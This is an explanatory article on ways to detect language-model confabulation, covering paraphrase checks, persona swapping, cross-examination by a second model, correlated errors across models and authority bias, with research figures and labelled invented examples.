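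Rewording also helps at temperatures near zero, where repeated answers hardly vary, because a new wording can still change which name is most likely.

### A paraphrase check step by step

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, turned this idea into an automatic check. It takes a question and the answer a model has given, then proceeds as follows:

1. A model writes ten rewordings of the question.
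2. A model compares each rewording with the original and discards any that changed the meaning.
3. The model under test answers each remaining rewording.
4. A model compares each new question and answer with the original pair, scoring 0 if they mean the same and 1 if they don't.
5. The average of these scores is the inconsistency score.

The fourth step compares question-answer pairs because rewording a question can reverse its answer. Answering "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as answering "no" to "Does 3691 have factors other than 1 and itself?"

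In one example, GPT-3.5 kept answering no to the repeated question "Is 3691 a prime number?", although 3691 is prime. It answered yes to "Is the number 3691 prime?", and two other rewordings also produced the right answer. A closer reading of the repeated answers would have raised doubts too, because one gave the factors as 7 and 13 and another as 7 and 19.

The table gives the AUROC of each method for GPT-3.5. Both methods compared the original answer with about ten others, so the gain did not come from collecting more answers.

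| Questions | Repeating the question | Rewording it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a number is prime | 0.659 | 0.994 |
| Whether a state ever had a senator from a given college | 0.561 | 0.997 |
| Open questions from HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 |
| Open questions from Natural Questions | 0.705 | 0.772 |

The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because every number in the test was prime and the researchers wrote the false answers themselves. The check could succeed because GPT-3.5 usually answered the rewordings correctly, which contradicted the false answer. If a model never learned about a trial, it has no right answer for a rewording to bring out. The open questions are a better guide to that case. The gain on them was about 0.07, with similar gains for GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2.

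Zhang and colleagues also had a second model answer the questions. In the best case this raised the score on HotpotQA to 0.880, but it did not help on Natural Questions. Most of the benefit of rewording came from the first few versions, and the researchers recommend two to four. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

### Confidence scores under changed wording

More recent work has examined how rewording affects measures of a model's confidence. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, used 7,731 facts, each in five wordings. For each fact, a model had to choose between statements such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran", and its choice was the statement to which it gave the highest probability. The researchers then calculated two confidence scores:

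- **The count** is the share of the five wordings that led to the final answer.
- **The average** also uses the model's probability for the answer. It adds up the probabilities from the wordings that led to the answer and divides by five.

If four of five wordings lead to "Afghanistan" with a probability of 0.6 each, the count gives 80% and the average gives 48%. The average was much more accurate. For Llama 3.1 8B, its mean squared error was 0.076, compared with 0.110 for the count. For OPT 125M, the smallest model with a similar design, the count's error was 0.273, which is worse than always stating 50%. A person using a chat window usually can't see the probabilities, so they can only use the count.

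Both scores outperformed the probability from a single wording in Llama 3.1 8B, but the comparison is uneven because the methods were tested on different sets of answers. When the wordings disagreed, Kissling and colleagues took the model's least confident answer as final. The models also chose from fixed lists, which is easier than naming a trial's authors.

A confidence score can also stay steady for a bad reason. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of measuring confidence on 11 models. They kept each question the same but reworded the instruction around it, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". When the answer kept its meaning, most confidence scores hardly changed.

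Most of the scores also hardly moved when the answer's meaning changed. The researchers measured how much more the scores differed between two different answers than between two wordings of the same answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, this difference for the models' stated confidence was 0.03 on science questions and 0.07 on questions about people, places and works. If the cardiologist says "95% sure" of Andersen in one conversation and "95% sure" of Patel in the next, the steady percentage is no evidence for either name.

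Such a score can still look good in tests. Xia and colleagues simulated a confidence score that depended only on the difficulty of the question, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83 because answers to easy questions are more often right. The study left out methods based on repeated sampling, so it doesn't show how those would compare.

### Known answers that a harmless prompt can change

A changed answer is a warning sign, but it may mean only that the new wording made the model fail to recall something it had encoded. *HACK*, an October 2025 paper by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, tried to measure how often this happens. It sorts wrong answers by whether the model knows the right one and by how certain it is of the wrong one:

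| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Does not know it | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The top row is failed recall, and the bottom row mixes confabulations with stored errors. "Certainty" here comes from the model's probabilities or the spread of its samples, not from its tone.

To find out what a model knew, the researchers showed it three worked examples and then asked a question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if all six were wrong. Only 3–5% of questions fell in between, and these were set aside. The three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, knew roughly two-thirds of the answers in the trivia set and one-third of those in Natural Questions.

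They then asked each model the known questions again with extra text in front. The table shows the range across the three models.

| Setting | Extra text | Known trivia answers lost | Known Natural Questions answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | An instruction to be accurate | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | A request for help in a particular character's voice | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice and Bob | A story about two students taking a hard test | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
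| Realistic | Ordinary requests and instructions | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |

Telling a model to be accurate did not prevent these errors. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when told to give "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses.

The extra text may not be responsible for all the losses. The second round of prompts contained one worked example instead of three, and the paper reports no comparison with one example and no extra text. The drop to one example could explain why four such different settings gave similar results. The scoring also required an exact match, which can mark correct answers as wrong, but when the researchers checked 40 supposed errors by hand, only one was a correct answer.

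Simhi and colleagues checked their sorting of facts into known and unknown by steering the models towards truthful answers. On the trivia questions, steering corrected 13–21% of the errors on known facts and 5–7% of the errors on unknown ones. Steering adds no facts, so this difference supports the six-answer test, although most errors on known facts remained. Where steering corrected errors on "unknown" facts, the models may have encoded knowledge that the six answers missed.

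### How much a changed answer should count

These results make a changed answer weaker evidence of invention than it might seem. If a new wording changes 10% of the names a network has encoded and 96% of the names it has invented, a changed name multiplies the odds that the network has encoded the right one by 0.10 ÷ 0.96, or about a tenth. The 10% is roughly in line with the losses on Natural Questions, and the 96% comes from the earlier example, in which two invented surnames match at most 4% of the time.

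For an obscure trial, a starting chance of 50% falls to 9%. For a famous trial, a starting chance of 90% falls only to 48%, so it is worth trying several more wordings before giving up on the answer. If one name keeps appearing and others turn up only occasionally, the model may well have learned it. In tests by Simhi and colleagues, different settings often caused errors on different questions. Of the questions whose answers a model knew but got wrong in at least one of two settings, it got only 29–47% wrong in both.

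Rewording will not expose every error, though. Models made 9–43% of their errors on known facts with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. Chat training may make this worse. The original Mistral 7B assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about a fifth of its wrong answers on known facts, while the chat version assigned at least 0.9 to about a fifth.

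These highly certain errors also tended to recur on the same questions. The overlap between two realistic prompts, measured as the number of questions in both groups of errors divided by the number in at least one, was 13–41%, compared with 4–14% for random groups of errors of the same size. If two prompts produced equally many such errors, that range would mean that 23–58% of them recurred. Some false answers would therefore survive a rewording and look certain even though the model had the right answer, but many would not.

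### Whose persona changes

The personas in this study all describe the person asking. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the same request for help in ten voices, including a hesitant speaker who says "um", a nervous grandmother, a bartender and an Australian who says "Crikey". None of the prompts gives the model a profession or any authority, so the persona setting does not test expert personas.

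*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) distinguishes between roles given to the model ("You are a/an") and roles given to the person it is talking to ("You are talking to a/an"). The cardiologist is a role of the first kind. The closest match in the study by Simhi and colleagues is the Alice and Bob story, in which the model answers as Bob, the weaker student, who only needs to pass. In five of the six comparisons, the model failed to give more of the answers it knew in this setting than in any other, but the margins were small. The story also contained deliberate spelling mistakes, so Bob's character may not have been the cause.

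### Swapping the persona

A persona swap keeps the question fixed and changes who answers it. A developer could ask for the trial's lead author under four system prompts, setting up a cardiologist, a medical librarian, a medical student and a plain assistant. Each persona would answer several times in separate conversations. The following results are invented:

| Persona | Five answers |
|---|---|
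| Cardiologist | Andersen five times |
| Librarian | Patel twice, declined three times |
| Student | Andersen once, Lindgren once, declined three times |
| Plain assistant | Declined five times |

Someone who sampled only the cardiologist would find perfect agreement. Excluding refusals, answers from the same persona match in 11 of 12 pairs, but answers from different personas match in only 5 of 24. Andersen seems to be a name that the cardiologist's role makes likely, not one the network reliably produces when asked about the trial.

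The difference between these two rates has a simple meaning. If one persona gives the possible answers probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and another gives them q₁, q₂ and so on, then

average match within a persona − match between personas = ½ × [(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …].

The difference is zero only when each answer is equally likely under both personas, and it grows as their answers diverge. The formula can also compare two wordings. In the Andersen and Patel example, it gives 0.905 − 0.095 = 0.81. With five answers from each persona, chance can easily create or hide a difference, so a developer would need many more answers to measure a small difference.

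If the student persona doesn't name the author, that doesn't count against Andersen, because the model may only be acting like a student. But if only the cardiologist persona ever gives a name, the role is probably why the model answers at all.

Agreement between personas is also limited evidence that an answer is correct, because all four run on the same weights and so are not independent. An error stored in those weights could appear under every persona, and so could an invented name that the wording of the question strongly suggests.

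A user of the company's chatbot can't properly swap its persona, because the system prompt stays in place. Asking the cardiologist to "answer as a librarian" only adds a second role to the first. Asking a general assistant is a better test if the assistant runs on the same network. If it runs on a different one, its answer may differ simply because that network learned different things.

### The medieval physician

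The strongest reason to swap personas is that some characters' roles require false answers. Suppose a system prompt describes a medieval physician trained on the works of Galen, and a user asks which organ makes the blood. The physician says the liver, as Galen taught, and will probably say so in every sample and after every rewording. Semantic entropy would then be zero, and a paraphrase check would miss the error. Yet the network very likely encodes the modern answer, bone marrow, and would give it as a plain assistant.

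The physician's false answer comes from Galen's theory, which the network learned from its training text, so it is not a confabulation. Nor is it an ordinary failure of recall, because the role calls for that answer. Agreement among the physician's answers shows that the network consistently represents what such a man would say, but it isn't evidence about where blood comes from.

Sturgeon and colleagues ran the closest experiments, although none of their 15 historical characters was a physician. Playing a character barely changed the model's internal readings of truth. Even after fine-tuning, the model defended the era's false beliefs only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims that the era accepted and 0.5% for falsehoods that the era had rejected. The model often withdrew a false belief while staying in character.

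Changing the persona works less well when training has built the character into the weights. After the deeper character training in the same study, Llama 3.3 70B denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The plain assistant is also a character shaped by training, so its answer is not a neutral reading of what the network encodes.

Users have little reason to suspect that a modern cardiologist persona might bias the model toward a particular false name, whereas they would expect a medieval physician to be wrong about blood. The model might, for instance, credit any large heart trial to a famous researcher in the field when answering as the cardiologist, but name someone else when answering as the librarian. Changing the persona would reveal the disagreement without showing which answer was right.

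### Studies that come close

No published study appears to have tested whether changing the persona can distinguish invented specifics from encoded knowledge, though several have used parts of such a design. *ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, repeating each request with 100 different personas and, as a control, 100 times with the same one. A persona-swap test needs this control because answers vary even when the persona stays the same. But the personas described the person asking, not the model, and the study measured how similar the answers were, not whether they were true.

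*Rethinking STS and NLI in Large Language Models* (2023) shows why the control matters. It compared ten roles with ten runs of a single role on tasks about sentence meaning, and found that the model's own uncertainty might explain more of the variation than the roles did. A developer who asked each of the four personas only once could easily mistake variation between runs for an effect of the persona.

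*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) gave models 31 personas and ran each persona ten times per item. Answers tended to be right when the personas agreed and were disproportionately likely to be wrong when they split. Within a single persona, consistency was a better guide to accuracy than stated confidence, with average correlations of 0.42 and 0.07. However, the models were judging how similar stories were, which they can do without recalling any facts.

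Settings other than the persona could also affect the result. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) proposes a measure of how much the set of questions a persona answers correctly changes between experimental settings. If a cardiologist persona answers questions correctly about one set of trials under one prompt format and a different set under another, a researcher who swaps personas under only one format could mistake an effect of the format for an effect of the persona.

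A direct test would ask about specifics that the network encodes, obscure ones that it does not, and trials that never took place. It would compare 20 answers from one persona with five answers from each of four personas, so that both methods use the same number of answers. Changing personas would be worthwhile if it detected invented answers with a higher AUROC, and especially if it detected those that the cardiologist persona repeats in all 20 samples.

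## Cross-examination by a second model

If a model names Andersen in every sample, after every rewording and under every persona, it passes all the checks described so far, even if he had nothing to do with the trial. Another approach is to ask the model about other things that would have to be true if he had led the trial. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, automated this by having one model, the examiner, question another, the examinee, about a claim the examinee had made. They took the idea from the courtroom, where a lawyer looks for contradictions in a witness's testimony.

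### The three stages

The examinee first answers a question in the form of a claim, such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera". The examination then has three stages:

1. **Setup.** A prompt gives the examiner the claim and asks it for questions that would test it. The examinee answers them one at a time.
2. **Follow-up questions.** The examiner reads the answers and replies yes or no when asked if it has more questions. If it does, the examinee answers those too. This continues until the examiner has no more questions or reaches a limit of five rounds.
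3. **Verdict.** The examiner decides from the answers whether the claim is correct or incorrect. If it gives neither verdict, the program counts the claim as rejected.

In the Hera example, one of the examiner's first questions was who the Greek god of marriage is. The examinee answered Hymenaeus, which contradicted its claim. After a follow-up question about Hymenaeus, the examiner rejected the claim.

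### Questions for the cardiologist

Suppose the cardiologist claims that a 2009 trial by Andersen, with 4,000 patients, set the usual dose of the heart drug and reduced hospital admissions by 23%. An examiner could ask questions like these:

| Kind of question | Example | An answer that would cast doubt on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Who led the trial behind the standard dose? | Patel |
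| Implication | When did researchers first give the drug to people? | 2011, two years after the trial |
| Part of the claim | How many patients in each group went into hospital? | 400 of 2,000 on placebo and 340 of 2,000 on the drug, a reduction of 15% |
| Evidence | Which journal published the results? | A journal founded in 2015 |

Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations by hand and found all four kinds. Questions about implications appeared in 87.5% of the examinations in which ChatGPT correctly caught a false claim. ChatGPT broke claims into parts in about 75% of its examinations, while GPT-3 did so in only 10%, which may be one reason ChatGPT was the better examiner.

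The question about admissions is demanding because the two counts have to fit the percentage, but the examinee can see its earlier claim and could produce counts that fit, such as 400 and 308. Henry, the patient who said he had adopted his children, did something similar. A developer could make this harder by asking each question in a new conversation that does not mention the claim, as Agrawal and colleagues did when they asked who wrote a paper.

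Asking a model about its evidence can lead it to invent more details, and an answer such as the *New England Journal of Medicine* is weak support because it is easy to guess. A developer could also put the questions to the same model without the cardiologist persona.

### Results from 2023

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on up to 1,000 questions from each of four sets. They measured precision, the share of rejected claims that were false, and recall, the share of false claims that the examiner rejected. F1 combines the two:

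F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, ChatGPT scored an F1 of 85.4 when it examined each of its own claims three times and took the majority verdict. The better of the two simpler methods, which told the model to say "I don't know" if it was unsure, scored 65.2.

The other simple method was to ask the model "Are you sure?" after each claim. Its precision was reasonable, but the model usually reaffirmed its false claims. The method caught only 18% to 36% of ChatGPT's false claims across the four sets, compared with 76% to 84% for the three examinations.

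The F1 scores make the simple methods look more useful than they were. About 54% of ChatGPT's PopQA claims were false, so an examiner that rejected every claim would have scored about 70, more than either simple method. Working back from the reported rates gives a clearer picture of what the examinations achieved per 1,000 claims:

| Verdict | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 457 | 68 |
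| Accepted | 87 | 388 |

About 18% of the accepted claims were still false. That is a large improvement on 54%, but not good enough for a drug dose.

Much of the apparent benefit of follow-up questions may have come from voting. Without these questions, GPT-3's F1 fell from 78.0 to 68.3 on Natural Questions and from 77.2 to 71.1 on trivia. But the higher figures come from a majority vote over three examinations. These differed because the program sampled their follow-up questions, so a vote would add little without them. Compared with a single examination, removing the follow-ups lowered GPT-3's score by only 0.2 to 3.9 points.

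Cohen and colleagues also told models to give false answers, such as that Fontenay is in "the beautiful country of Antarctica". With three examinations per claim, ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of these answers. They are more like the lies of a cardiologist told to exaggerate than like confabulations, because the network may have encoded the right answer.

The models in these tests are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would do. The method's weaknesses are more likely to still apply.

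### False answers that support one another

Cross-examination relies on false claims to produce contradictions, but some false claims do not produce any. In about 80% of the examinations where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered at least one question wrongly. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the network may have encoded a consistent set of false facts.

One examinee gave the number of vertices on an octahedron as eight, when it is six. When asked again, it repeated the number and added that three edges met at each vertex, a description that fits a cube. A question about faces might have exposed the mistake, because eight vertices with three edges each make twelve edges and therefore six faces, whereas an octahedron has eight faces.

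The medieval physician would be even harder to catch. Galen's medicine is a system in which claims about the liver, the blood and the veins support each other, so the physician could answer dozens of questions without a contradiction.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often contradictions expose shared errors. They gave pairs of models claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", each with its opposite. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so the error can be detected without knowing the answer. A model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is also wrong, but it doesn't contradict itself.

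After the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers. The remaining errors were consistent, so this kind of check could not find them. More careful questioning might expose some of them, but only if the models' other answers conflict with the false ones.

### Harder questions or independent knowledge

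A second model can ask questions that expose contradictions, and it can contribute knowledge that the first model lacks. These benefits are easy to confuse because the phrase "a second model" suggests both.

In two of the three settings that Cohen and colleagues tested, the same model, GPT-3 in one and ChatGPT in the other, served as both examiner and examinee under different prompts. Both roles used the same weights, so the examiner had no extra facts and the gains in those settings came from the questioning. The answer Hera was a failure of recall, since the same model gave Hymenaeus as soon as the examiner asked. If the model playing the cardiologist never learned about the trial, an examiner running on that model can show that the story is inconsistent, but it can't supply the right author.

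In the third setting, ChatGPT examined LLaMA 7B, a much weaker model. ChatGPT may have used its own knowledge to choose questions or reach a verdict, but the study did not measure how much this helped, since it never had LLaMA examine itself or ChatGPT judge the claims without asking questions. The results on PopQA were also less impressive than the F1 of 82.5 suggests. About three-quarters of LLaMA's claims were false, and by the same calculation as before, so were roughly half of the claims ChatGPT accepted.

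An experiment could separate the two benefits by checking the same claims in four ways. The examiner would be either the same model as the examinee or a different one, and it would reach its verdict either with or without questioning the examinee.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a similar check in which the second model doesn't question the first. They compared several ways of using the second model to find the first one's errors, all with small models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC for each method and for semantic entropy, which uses only the first model's own samples.

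| Check | MMLU | Trivia with a source text | Trivia from memory | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the second model whether the answer is correct | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Measure how much the answer surprises the second model | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Compare the answer with the second model's own | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Sample the first model ten times | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

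Asking a second model for a verdict on an answer was little better than guessing, but comparing the answer with the second model's own worked much better. The second models evidently contained useful information that a yes-or-no question did not bring out. Larger models might give better verdicts, and an examiner that has read the examinee's answers has more evidence to use. Even so, a developer should have the second model answer the question itself before it judges the first model's answer.

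On trivia questions answered from memory, sampling the first model ten times worked about as well as comparing its answers with a second model's. This is the test closest to recalling a trial's author.

### How independent two models are

Agreement between two models is good evidence only if they rarely make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, where questions usually had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

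Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing two weak models with two strong ones may therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones more likely to match. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, partly because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

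Adding more models helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge 1,000 items and found an average correlation between their errors of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For nine judges this gives 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

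*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem in 15 models. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

Using models from different developers seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana show why it may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, the share of false claims that both accept is

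p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose the cardiologist's network and the examiner each accept 30% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 9% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 16.6%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 14.5%, while halving the examiner's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 10.4%. In this example, a more accurate examiner helps more than one from a different developer.

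Those two correlations are averages within and between model families, measured with one kind of probe on the models' internal activity. With that probe, pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These figures come from probes, so the effect on written answers could differ.

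Nearly all of these studies gave the models a fixed set of options or claims. That makes shared errors more likely, because every model can choose the same tempting wrong option. Invented surnames can vary far more. On trivia, Tan and colleagues found that other models seldom repeated one model's stable errors.

The evidence on citations also favours comparing models. Under Naser's strict scoring, 16.5% of the titles that only one of his ten models gave matched a real paper, compared with 87.4% of those that two models gave. Part of the difference arises because many models give the same famous papers, but models also seem rarely to produce the same fake title independently. Models from the same family shared more titles than most other pairs. Of all the titles that GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano gave, 54% came from both, compared with 15% to 25% for most pairs. A model from another developer is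 therefore still the better choice for checking a citation.

Two models can invent the same answer, though. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), models wrote multiple-choice questions about things that don't exist and marked one answer to each as correct. Thirteen models from four families chose the marked answer 54% of the time on average. If the cardiologist invents a trial and asks another model to choose between four possible findings, the second model may well choose the one the cardiologist made up, so the examiner should ask open questions instead.

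### When the examiner lacks the fact

Several recent methods skip the interrogation and compare what different models say. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, added together two quantities:

- **Disagreement within the model** is 1 minus the average similarity between its own answers.
- **Extra disagreement between models** is the average similarity between its own answers minus their average similarity to other models' answers.

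The sum is 1 minus the similarity to the other models' answers. If the cardiologist's model outputs "Andersen" every time and the others output "Patel", the first quantity is zero but the sum is high.

The researchers compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models. The five-model method separated right answers from wrong ones better on average in all ten sets of tasks. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Claude's improved score was still only a little better than guessing.

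Other models were most useful when the first model was very consistent. Among the 5% of answers with the least internal disagreement, the wrong ones differed more from other models' answers than the right ones did. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) also combines agreement within a model with agreement between models, but it uses the second model only when the first one's answers are moderately inconsistent. A cardiologist persona that always says Andersen would therefore never trigger the check.

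None of this helps if the other models have not learned about the trial. Gorbett and Jana's measure of surprise shows what happens. The second model reads the answer, and a program averages how improbable it found each token:

surprise = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the second model gave to a token. For a surname that is one token long, this is simply 1 ÷ p. The probabilities here are invented:

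- If the second network has learned that Andersen led the trial and gives the name 95%, the surprise is 1.05.
- If it has learned that Patel did and gives Andersen 0.1%, the surprise is 1,000.
- If it has never learned about the trial and gives Andersen 4% because the name is common in the field, the surprise is 25.

A score of 25 shows that the second network could not predict the name, but that would be just as true if Andersen were right. Someone who treated the score as disagreement would reject many true claims about obscure trials.

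In the researchers' tests on trivia with a source text, the measure worked much better when the second model was clearly more accurate than the first. The AUROC was 0.78 for those pairs and 0.59 for more evenly matched ones. When Qwen 7B checked Mistral 7B, which was almost equally accurate, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing. A measure of Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.847 on the same answers.

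An examiner in this position can still look for contradictions, but it has no independent knowledge of the trial. Unless it says so, the user may take the lack of contradictions as confirmation that the claim is true. The examiner in *LM vs LM* had to choose between "correct" and "incorrect". A third verdict of "cannot tell" would be more honest and could prompt the user to look the claim up.

### Examiners and authority

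The examining model may also defer to the cardiologist persona's confident, authoritative tone. No study cited here tested this directly. Several studies from 2026 found that authority and confident wording can change models' answers, but those models were answering questions or responding to claims, not examining another model.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note saying that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In seven of the models, the note changed 45% to 88% of the answers that had been right without it. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers. In the five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion of the same wrong answer misled the models least and the verified source misled them most. In most models, a user who claimed to be an expert had less influence than the verified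 source.

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) tested the effect of advice's source separately from that of its tone. The experiment used one model, Qwen3.5-27B, and 300 multiple-choice questions that the model reliably answered correctly. Each prompt contained a note recommending a wrong option. Attributing the note to a professor or the session's organiser, instead of another participant, raised the error rate by about 10 points, or by about 25 if the note also included a persuasive false argument. Stating the wrong answer flatly instead of hedging raised the error rate by 16 points without the argument and 27 with it.

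These effects add up. The error rate was 6.6% when the model read a hedged note from another participant just before answering, and 49.9% when it read a flat statement from the organiser instead. The cardiologist's answer has both features, since it comes from a named authority and contains no "I think".

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) introduces AuthorityBench, a test that attaches real or invented citations to true and false claims. Invented citations raised the error rate on true claims in all seven models, by 3 to 22 points, and real citations raised it in six of them.

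When the claim was false, invented citations increased errors in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 4 31B and Phi-4 Mini, but reduced them by about 7 to 14 points in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini. The last three therefore did worse on true claims and better on false ones, as would happen if a citation made them more likely to reject the claim it accompanied rather than accept it. About half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, which may have been a good reason for doubt.

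An examiner that reacted to citations like Claude Haiku 4.5 might be more likely to reject the cardiologist's invented trial, but it might also reject real trials. One that reacted like the Gemma models might more often accept invented trials and reject real ones. Developers would need to test their own examiner on true and false claims with citations.

### Removing the credentials

The examiner does not need to know that a senior cardiologist made the claim. A program could remove the persona's credentials and tone and divide the rest into separate claims. Suppose the original reply says, "In my thirty years of practice, no trial has mattered more than Andersen's landmark 2009 study, which conclusively showed a 23% reduction in admissions." The examiner could receive:

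1. Andersen led a trial of this drug.
2. The trial's results appeared in 2009.
3. The trial found a 23% reduction in hospital admissions.

The rewriting has to keep anything that affects whether a claim is true, such as the dose, the patient group and what the drug was compared with. It should also preserve uncertainty. If the cardiologist said "about 23%", writing "23%" would make the claim more precise than the original.

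Some evidence suggests that plain wording helps. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave seven models the same false statements in several kinds of prompt. Most models objected less often when a professor mentioned the statement while asking for relevant papers than when the prompt asked, "Is the following statement true?" The two prompts set different tasks, so the professor's title may not have caused the difference. But even when the task stayed the same, models objected less to a falsehood from a textbook than to one from a friend.

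A stronger precaution is to have the examiner answer an open question, such as who led the trial, before it sees the name Andersen. Ni's results suggest that this could protect it from being swayed by a wrong claim. On questions that the tested model got right only some of the time, a short wrong note led it to abandon 27.6% of its correct answers. When the prompt also contained the model's own earlier reasoning and answer, it abandoned only 1.9%.

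The same protection applied to wrong answers. A short correct note fixed 80% of the model's mistakes when its earlier answer was absent, but only 23% when that answer was present. An examiner that first guessed Patel might therefore reject a true claim about Andersen. Such an error is acceptable if a disagreement only sends the claim for further checking, but not if the examiner's verdict is final.

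Removing the credentials does not stop the examinee from answering every question with "In my clinical experience", so the program would have to strip such claims from the answers as well. Removing credentials also leaves persuasive false arguments in place, and these did more harm in Ni's experiment than a title or a confident tone alone.

### Compared with looking the claim up

ChatGPT asked seven questions per examination on average, with about two rounds of follow-ups. Including the prompts used to get the questions and the verdict, each examination takes roughly 14 model calls, or about 40 for a majority vote over three examinations. Checking the cardiologist's reply would require these calls for each of its three claims.

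Looking up a citation is usually quicker and more reliable than asking a second model about it. Naser's program searched three databases in a median of 1.2 seconds per citation. A matching record is direct evidence that a paper exists, which agreement between models cannot provide. A failed search is weaker evidence that the paper doesn't exist. When Naser had a model with web search check 75 citations that his program had failed to match, it found that 8 were real.

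A program should copy the details straight from the database record. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database may still invent or corrupt details as it processes the search results. Someone would still have to check the 23% in the paper itself.

A second model can cross-examine claims that no database lists, such as a statistic in the middle of a paragraph. But if a fact is too obscure for any index, the second model may not have learned it either, and cross-examination can then only find contradictions. The method may be most practical for setting priorities when a report contains hundreds of specifics and nobody has time to check them all. People could start with the rejected claims and any accepted claim that would affect a patient's dose.
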